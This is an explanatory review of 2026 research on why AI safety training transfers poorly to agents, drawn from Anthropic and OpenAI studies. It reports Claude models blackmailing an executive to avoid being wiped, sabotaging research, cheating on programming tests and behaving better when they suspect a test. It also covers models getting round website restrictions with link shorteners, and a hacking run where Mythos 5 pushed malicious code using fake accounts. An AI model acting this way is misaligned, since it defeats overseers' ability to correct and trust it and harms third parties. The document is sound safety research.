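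Anthropic found that safety training on chat transferred poorly to agents with tools in Claude 4, a family of models from 2025. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of these models' safety training used chat data without tools. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. The researchers then tested which of several new kinds of training data improved agents' behaviour. Most of their experiments used SFT because it is quicker to repeat, but they report similar effects with the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

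### Three scenarios that tempt the model

A honeypot is an invented situation that gives a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In the blackmail honeypot, the model handles email for a fictional organisation and has instructions to serve American interests. The emails reveal that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe the model with senior management's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair, or it can answer the emails and accept the decision. The other two honeypots give it a chance to sabotage research or to frame somebody for crimes.

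The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful option. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4, the largest model in the family, blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Most of the experiments used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had an average misalignment rate of 22% across the three honeypots.

Models that chose blackmail often wrote that it was ethically doubtful, then argued that their assigned goal mattered more, so ignorance of ethics doesn't seem to explain the blackmail.

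### Where the behaviour came from

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The safety training had rewarded this kind of behaviour by mistake.
- Some other part of the training, such as the part that builds skills, had taught the model something that generalised badly.
- The safety training didn't cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

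Anthropic's researchers now think the gap in coverage is largely responsible. On this account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go, and in plenty of science fiction, AI systems turn on people.

Two experiments support this. In a honeypot about cancer research, Sonnet 4 committed sabotage much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The rate was still high with the name Claude, but the difference suggests that the effect of the safety training depended partly on the AI being called Claude. The researchers also trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, and then on ordinary chats. Its misalignment rate was significantly lower than that of a model trained on the chats alone, although the stories weren't based on blackmail or the other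 honeypots.

The case against the other two explanations is less complete. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misalignment kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model with none of the new data, so the rewards can't have been encouraging it. This is good evidence about the safety rewards, but those runs used only tasks that target harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about whether training for coding or other skills had a bad side effect. Stories about kind AIs might also counteract misaligned behaviour whatever its origin.

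### Near copies of the test

The researchers tried training on situations like the honeypots. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They sampled responses, used a model judge to discard those in which the AI chose the unethical option, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. Although every example showed the right choice in a situation very similar to the test, the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

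Selecting the responses with Anthropic's preference model, the explicit reward model that the company used for RLHF, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that its scores were a poor guide to how an agent should behave in such a situation. If so, the reward model also transferred poorly, and reinforcement learning against it would not have fixed the behaviour, however many agent tasks the developers had added.

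The researchers next changed how they generated the responses, adding instructions to the system prompt, the developer's text that comes before a conversation. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the model's role, oppose deception, work within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers removed these instructions before training, as OpenAI did in deliberative alignment.

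Both sets of responses rejected the unethical option. In one example without the added instructions, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats wrote mainly about safety and repairs and dismissed sabotage in a sentence or two. In an example with the instructions, an AI worked through its obligations one by one and noted that changing performance data would falsify records. Training on responses produced with the instructions cut the misalignment rate to about 3%, and roughly tripling the data cut it to about 1%.

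| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | – | 22% |
| Near copies, good choices only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near copies, with ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers repeated some of these measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so the drop from 15% to 3% doesn't come from having more examples. They conclude that the reasons in a response matter more than the action. The results fit that conclusion, but the better responses also stated the rules more often and more firmly. Training on responses that repeated the rules without giving reasons would show whether the model had learned from the rules or the reasons.

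### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In the last dataset in the table, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without using tools. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers by accident. The model declines to choose a threshold, suggests ways to speed up approval and says the decision belongs with the grid's operations staff and leadership.

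Training on three million tokens of this advice lowered the misalignment rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of near copies. The advice-trained model also did better than the models trained on near copies in a separate automated assessment of a wider range of misbehaviour. Chat training therefore transferred to agents, which it had failed to do for Claude 4.

The datasets differed in the quality of their responses as well as in subject, so subject alone may not explain the result. For the advice data, the researchers added a step in which Claude reread each response alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a long statement of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, only 3 points below that of the untreated model. Leaving out a similar rewrite of the prompts made almost no difference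 (2%).

The unrewritten advice was made in roughly the same way as the near copies that reached 3%, by a model with added instructions in its system prompt. The near copies did far better, although they contained about ten times as much text. The rewriting accounts for most of the advice data's success. To learn what the change of subject contributed, someone would have to rewrite 3 million tokens of near-copy responses in the same way and compare them with the advice data.

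This result also means that the lack of tools in the data can't have been the only reason chat training failed in Claude 4. Chats without tools were enough to fix most of the behaviour once their content was right.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution directly, using a method similar to the model spec midtraining described earlier. Claude wrote the training documents, including blog posts, podcast transcripts, essays and stories consistent with the constitution, and the SFT stage was only a short round of ordinary chats. With a large set of documents that emphasised stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

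These percentages are for blackmail alone, in models with only light tuning, so they aren't comparable with the 22% for Sonnet 4. The remaining rate is nearly one run in five. The method also needs a lot of text. The researchers used up to 350 million tokens and the blackmail rate was still falling, so a larger set might lower it further. OpenAI has had weaker results with alignment documents.

About 12,000 of the stories portrayed an AI with good "mental health", for example one that sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated what the character was thinking. These stories had nothing to do with danger, but adding them to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

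A model might learn to recite the constitution without following it, as the clerk models in the trading experiment did. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this and found that models which recalled more facts about the constitution also blackmailed less. They infer that the models had absorbed the content to some extent. The correlation supports this only weakly, because the models were trained on different numbers of documents, and training on more documents could improve both scores independently. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still showed this gap.

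The benefit survived further training. The researchers gave the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness to several versions of a small model, some trained on the documents and some not. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout.

### Tools that the model never uses

The simplest intervention kept the user's words and changed only the text around them. In Anthropic's existing reinforcement learning for harmlessness, a typical prompt was a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. The researchers added tool definitions, which describe programs the model may call, and wrote longer and more varied system prompts. No request needed the tools. Models trained on a mixture of the old and new prompts improved faster on the honeypots.

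One explanation is that chat training teaches a model to be careful when a prompt looks like a chat. Tool definitions appear in nearly every agent's prompt, so a model that has never seen them in safety training could treat them as a sign that different rules apply. The experiment can't confirm this, because the system prompts changed along with the tools. Some of the new prompts described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable, and training on those prompts might have produced the improvement without the tools. The improvement was also modest. Kutasov and colleagues call it "small but significant" where they report the experiment, although they call it substantial in their introduction.

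Anthropic's researchers also acknowledge that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, and that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They don't fully understand why training on documents teaches the constitution better than training on chats. Other companies' models and training systems may respond differently. The researchers don't think any of these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. The honeypots cover only three situations, so a score of zero doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

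### How training spoils a test

Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near copies of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no near copies in its training. In the experimental models, too, training on near copies lowered the honeypot score without improving results on the broader assessment.

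A held-out evaluation is informative because a model that still has the underlying problem will probably fail it. Suppose a model without the problem always passes, while a model with it passes one time in ten. A pass then makes the odds that the problem is gone ten times higher. If the developer trains on near copies of the evaluation until both kinds of model always pass, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. The training may have helped, but this test can no longer measure whether it did.

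Anthropic writes that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, meaning that it never blackmailed anyone in the test. This is evidence of transfer for Opus 4.5 and later models, which were not trained on that kind of scenario, but not for Haiku 4.5.

Even without such training, a test becomes less reliable if researchers keep using it to choose their data. Kutasov and colleagues stress how much they gained from trying many versions of each dataset. If ten datasets all produced models with a true misalignment rate of 3%, and each model were tested on 300 runs, the lowest of the ten measured rates would typically be about 1.5% by chance alone. The advice data's lead on the second, broader assessment is therefore stronger evidence than its honeypot score, provided that the researchers didn't also use that assessment to choose the dataset.

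The remedy is to keep writing new tests. In a later study, Anthropic tested agents in a wider range of simulated workplaces and found that some altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human stand-in.

### What a low score means when models recognise tests

Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have read about it. But a model can suspect it is being tested without having seen the test before, which researchers call evaluation awareness. An AI that finds both a plan to delete it and a secret about the person responsible in a single inbox has good reason to be suspicious. Kutasov and colleagues don't include evaluation awareness in their list of limitations.

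Awareness of being tested affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic's researchers found patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent the artificial nature of a situation, and that the blackmail emails activated them. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. The improvement over Claude 4 was therefore partly real, but the near-zero score overstated it.

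According to Anthropic, the model's internal recognition of tests had grown stronger during training. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas could plausibly have taught it to recognise them, though nobody has shown that this was the cause. OpenAI's models show a similar side effect. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* reports that scheming fell thirtyfold in o3 and o4-mini when they were trained against it, while their awareness of their situation increased.

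Newer models show even more suspicion that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

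To see what this could do to a score, let $q$ be the share of test runs that the model takes to be a test. Let $m_{\text{test}}$ be its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and $m_{\text{real}}$ its rate in the runs it takes to be real. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = q\, m_{\text{test}} + (1-q)\, m_{\text{real}}.$$

If $q$ were 0.96 and the model always behaved well when it recognised a test, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% would mean a rate of 25% in situations it believed were real. A perfect score would also be weak evidence, because only eight of 200 runs would show how the model behaves when it thinks the stakes are real, and eight good results are compatible with a true rate as high as 31% in those situations.

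This is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. A careful model might raise the question nearly every time and usually conclude that the situation is real, or behave the same either way. But the written reasoning can also understate awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI found that recent models can solve harder problems than earlier ones without writing out their working, and are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to.

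Anthropic's own measure is more relevant. It counts audit transcripts in which the model internally treats the situation as a test and this influences a substantive choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the score. cheema argues that developers should aim for evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

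A simple way to measure invariance is to change only what the model believes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a programming honeypot that rewards cheating, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, a new Anthropic model, from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%.

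peralice calls this work tentative, and it covers one honeypot and one sentence. The sentence might also act as a hint about what the developer wants, in which case the model is being obedient rather than strategic. Still, the difference between the two models is large. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, despite near-zero cheating in most of peralice's honeypots.

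### Conduct on real websites

Reports from outside the simulations offer a partial check. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
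- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

None of this resembles blackmail, so it doesn't contradict the perfect scores, but it does show that they cover a narrow range of behaviour. In the blackmail test, the model faces an obvious moral choice about a person. On the websites, it met an obstacle in the middle of a task and found a way past it, which may not look like a moral choice. Training on ethical dilemmas could leave this habit of working around obstacles unchanged. The cases also don't provide a rate to compare with the honeypot scores, because that would require the number of tasks in which a model could have broken a rule but didn't.

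In a more serious incident in July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Because the model had been told to hack something, the 21% rate does not show how often it would act this way in everyday use.

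Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief in a simulation may therefore have been more an excuse for the attacks than their cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

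In the programming honeypot, a reminder of the test improved behaviour. In the hacking exercise, the belief that nothing was real went along with worse behaviour. Evaluation awareness therefore may not always make a model look better than it is. Anthropic faced this problem in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulated version of an earlier Mythos 5 incident. Both did harm substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. In every case of harm, the model had first stated that the environment was simulated. Since that was true, the result doesn't show what the models would have done to real people.

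Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests based on the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes two possible explanations: improved training and awareness of the test. Either would lower the attack rate in a simulation, so a lower rate can't show which explanation is right.

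## From one subject area to others: OpenAI's experiments

Anthropic's advice data improved the behaviour of agents although it contained no examples of agents. Two OpenAI studies from 2026 tested for transfer across similar gaps between training and evaluation, and got different results. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good behaviour in realistic conversations, which improved scores on dozens of other tests. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March, describes training models on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. This changed the models' answers to closely related questions but had little consistent effect elsewhere.

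### Harm that spreads from narrow training

The first study grew out of a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later experiments that produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The affected models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the narrow training hadn't simply erased their safety training.

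Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly. They used a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training to partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

One explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many characters, and harmful examples make a harmful character more likely whatever the subject. If so, training on good behaviour in one subject might strengthen a good character in every subject. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this. They had also noticed that OpenAI models trained on a lot of health data did especially well on alignment tests.

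### Rewards for fifteen traits

The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. They also chose 12 subject areas, such as health, law, education and engineering. For each training example, they gave a language model a description of one trait and one subject, then had it write a realistic conversation in which behaving well was difficult. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response.

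In one example, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes, but changing them means updating the firmware while most of the robots are working. To meet the criteria, a response should choose the least risky option, include a way to stop and undo the update, and state the remaining risk plainly. A response that simply obeyed or flatly refused would not meet them.

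Reinforcement learning (RL) then made responses that met the criteria more likely. The criteria serve the same purpose as an explicit reward model, but they are written in words.

These conversations made up 5% of the RL data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The baseline started from the same model and received the same amount of RL compute, all on standard data. It was needed because RL can change alignment scores even when it rewards something unrelated to alignment. In OpenAI's document study, scores on nearly all the chat tests rose while the models trained on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. Comparing the trained model with the model before RL would have mixed any such improvement with the effect of training on the traits.

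### Results on 53 other evaluations

On new conversations of the same kind, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607. The researchers then ran 53 evaluations that had been built independently of the trait data. These covered deception, scheming, medical advice and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task). Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. If the baseline stands in for the untuned model, the retained gain is about 45%, but this is only a rough guide because the evaluations use different scales.

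With 53 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make two or three look significant. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results counted as significant. After the correction, 30 evaluations showed significant gains and 3 showed significant declines. The other 20 differences could be due to chance.

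The evaluations differ from the training data in format, subject and grading, but less in the behaviour they reward. The researchers took the traits from recurring concerns in the alignment literature, and many of the evaluations address the same concerns. For example, honesty is rewarded both in a conversation about correcting a false medical claim and in a test for deception. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this overlap and treat it as part of their hypothesis that many kinds of good behaviour depend on a few shared traits.

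### Health alone, and everything except health

The researchers trained further models to find out whether the gains came from overlap between the subjects in training and testing. Each used a different 5% of the data:

| The 5% of RL data | Tested on | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trait rewards, all subjects | 53 alignment and health evaluations | Better on 44, average gain 9.1 points |
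| Trait rewards, health only | 19 evaluations outside health | Better on 17, average gain 11.3 points |
| Trait rewards, no health or science | Health and mental health | Gains similar to the full model's |
| Same conversations, rewards for general helpfulness | 10 alignment and health evaluations | No significant gains |

The health-only model is the clearest case of transfer between subjects. It improved significantly on fourteen evaluations and got significantly worse on one. On programming tasks where a program can pass the tests only by cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Conversations about symptoms and treatments contain nothing about software tests, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps to admit when it can't do what the user wants. Its 3.7-point gain on a test of general misalignment could be chance. The two averages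 in the table come from different sets of evaluations, so they don't show that health data work better than a mixture.

In the opposite test, the researchers removed health and science from the trait conversations but not necessarily from the standard data, which may well have included medical questions. Any such questions were in the baseline's training data too, so they can't explain the gain. But the model may have been applying its new behaviour to a subject it was still being trained on, which is easier than applying it to a new one.

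The helpfulness control shows that the conversations weren't enough by themselves. Training on the same prompts with a reward for following instructions and being generally helpful didn't significantly improve any of the ten evaluations, whereas the trait rewards significantly improved seven. The control also suggests that ordinary differences between training runs are small, which the study's error bars don't measure because they reflect variation between test questions, not between repeated runs.

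The trait-trained model also scored 7.1 points higher than the baseline on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as evidence that training in the traits does not reduce ability. But the gain in software engineering is surprising because it is almost as large as the average gain in alignment. Careful planning may help with code, or the baseline run may have scored slightly low by chance. Repeating both runs a few times would help distinguish these explanations.

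### Refusals and recognised tests

The trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday chats. To check whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers looked only at prompts that both models had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11 points on average, so the researchers concluded that refusals don't account for the improvement.

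That is right for the average, but the gains differed widely between evaluations. Seven of the 20 are the researchers' own trait tests, which resemble the training data. The average gain was 20 points on those and 6 points on the other 13. On the tests of scheming, deception in written reasoning, deception involving images, and compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, the gain was less than 2 points, while refusals rose by 6 to 11 points. Much of the improvement on these four tests therefore seems to come from declining more often. Declining may be the best response to a prompt that invites deception, and this comparison leaves out the prompts where the model learned to decline. Still, a model that declines more often hasn't necessarily become more honest when it answers.

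The model might also have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real ChatGPT traffic, which should contain fewer signs of a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, so the improvement isn't limited to artificial prompts. But the average gain across these 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Recognising tests could explain part of the gap, though the real conversations may have left less room to improve.

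### Resistance to harmful prompts and training

The researchers then tried to undo the good behaviour by telling the models to play a harmful role, such as a careless medical adviser. The trait-trained model's scores on health tests fell at most half as much as the baseline's. A helpful role improved both models about equally, so the trait-trained model hadn't become less responsive to instructions in general.

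They also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. The trait-trained model got worse at medicine, but its behaviour outside medicine deteriorated much less than the comparison model's. Here the comparison model had received no RL, so the smaller deterioration could come from RL in general rather than from the trait training. The researchers acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary.

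### Correlations between alignment evaluations

If good behaviour depends on a few shared traits, a model that does well on one alignment evaluation should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and 33 evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

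The average correlation was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, the average nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the evaluations do have a little in common. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.107 means that a model that beats another on one evaluation has about a 54% chance of beating it on a second. Improvement on a single benchmark is therefore very weak evidence of how a model would do on another. Even EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both measure reward hacking, did not correlate strongly.

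Several evaluations are more useful together. The researchers computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of evaluations that captures the most variation between models. It accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. When they left out one evaluation and predicted its results from the component computed on the rest, the average correlation was 0.288, which corresponds to about a 60% chance of ranking two models correctly.

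These weak correlations may seem hard to reconcile with a training method that improved 44 of 53 scores. A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose that the standardised score of model $i$ on evaluation $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = \sqrt{\rho}\; g_i + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; e_{ij},$$

where $g_i$ is a shared trait and $e_{ij}$ is specific to that evaluation. Any two evaluations then have a correlation of $\rho$. With $\rho$ at 0.107, the weight on the shared trait is about 0.33, so released models differ mainly in the specific parts. But training that raised the shared trait by three standard deviations would raise every score by about one. Correlations across released models are therefore a poor guide to how widely a training method will transfer. The only way to find out is to train a model and run many evaluations.

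The figure of 0.107 may also be low because these models come from one company and resemble one another. Random error in each evaluation lowers correlations further. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found much more agreement. They tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios covering behaviours such as honesty, safety and manipulation, and concluded that one general factor runs through most of them. Their models differed widely, with average scores from 2.92 to 4.66 out of 5.

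However, Petrova and Burden used a single benchmark and a single model judge, so part of their general factor could come from that judge's scoring biases. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect this. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks from many sources and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often correlated weakly. Whether two benchmarks both used a model judge predicted their similarity better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept.

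A higher score for refusing harmful requests can even be a warning of over-refusal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds that a single factor explains 47% of the variation, while three explain 77%. On one of the three factors, benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests and a benchmark for over-refusal lie at opposite ends.

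### Documents about good and bad AIs

OpenAI's document study followed up an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. That experiment used multiple-choice questions in which an AI could act well or badly, for instance by lying to avoid being shut down. For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers generated thousands of stories, articles and papers about AIs in similar situations, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. When documents about good choices made up about 1% of the data, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions without documents, it fell from 40% to 6%, although these questions had the same format and covered related risks. After SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models made bad choices 34% of the time without the documents and 9% with them.

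OpenAI tested whether this would work in a larger model that learns to reason, and whether it would change behaviour outside such questions. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AIs that choose well, trained another on the same number of documents about AIs that choose badly, and gave the third none. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training that could have hidden the documents' effect.

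On the multiple-choice questions, the good-documents version scored highest and the bad-documents version lowest, as expected. However, all three versions scored much higher than in the original experiment, and the differences between them were smaller.

The versions did not rank in that order on seven chat tests. Those trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five of them. The version trained on good documents behaved better in a blackmail scenario, but the one trained on bad documents did better on a set of difficult conversations in twelve subject areas, a test much like the one in the trait study. On every chat test, both did at least as well as the version trained without documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI alignment may help however the AI in them behaves, because it makes the topic more prominent. In *Alignment Pretraining* too, models trained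 on documents about bad AIs behaved better after SFT and DPO than models trained without such documents.

The agent tests measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks. The version trained on good documents did best on two of the tests and worst on another, and the three averages did not differ significantly.

This is fair evidence that these documents had no large, consistent effect on agents, because comparing good documents with bad ones should have doubled any effect of their content. But the effect was small even on the questions closest to the documents, so there was little to transfer. A modest benefit for agents could also have gone undetected.

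### Why the results differ

The two OpenAI studies and Anthropic's work with documents differ in nearly every part of the design:

| | OpenAI, traits | OpenAI, documents | Anthropic, documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Conversations with written criteria | Stories, articles and papers about AIs' choices | Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories |
| Stage | RL | Between pretraining and reasoning training | Between pretraining and chat training |
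| Training before the tests | Nothing further | SFT and RL without safety data | A short SFT stage, sometimes followed by RL for harmlessness |
| Model | An OpenAI model of undisclosed size | About the size of o4-mini | The pretrained models behind two Claude models |
| Main tests | 53 evaluations of many kinds | Multiple choice, chat and agents | Blackmail and other honeypots |

The trait study rewarded the model's behaviour directly and tested it immediately afterwards. The documents only described behaviour, and a long stage of training that never rewarded it followed. Baines and colleagues found that such a stage can weaken what a model has learned. They trained models on documents about an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four. The models followed the other four rules less and less as fine-tuning went on.

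The contrast therefore doesn't show that rewards generalise better than documents. A fairer test would first give the trait-trained model the same further training in mathematics and code. The trait study also used no document training beforehand, so it doesn't show how the two methods would work together. Kutasov and colleagues combined documents with RL for harmlessness, and the resulting model behaved better than one given the same RL without the documents.

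Anthropic's positive result is harder to explain away, because it also came from documents. The amount of text was nearly the same, at up to 350 million tokens, so quantity is unlikely to explain the difference. A small set of stories about well-behaved AIs helped Anthropic's models, so fiction isn't the problem either. Timing also looks like a less likely explanation, because in *Alignment Pretraining* most of the benefit remained when the researchers added documents only during the last tenth of the base model's training. However, they mixed the documents with ordinary text, and OpenAI did not.

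The documents' content and the later training are more plausible explanations. Anthropic's documents described one character in detail, gave reasons for its values and used the finished model's name, whereas OpenAI's described many fictional AIs, each making one choice. In Anthropic's persistence test, the later RL targeted harmlessness, so it rewarded the behaviour that the documents had encouraged. OpenAI's RL did not reward the behaviour that its documents had encouraged. Training a model on documents like Anthropic's and then applying OpenAI's later training would distinguish between the two explanations.

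The two companies' results also conflict less than they appear to. In the blackmail scenario, the only one both companies tested, OpenAI's model did better after good documents than after bad ones or none. Half of OpenAI's agent tests measured cheating on impossible programming tasks, a form of reward hacking, which Kutasov and colleagues never expected their documents to prevent. Anthropic also had more room to find an effect, because its comparison model blackmailed in 65% of runs. Correlations between evaluations were as low as 0.107, so two teams using different tests could easily reach different conclusions about the same method.
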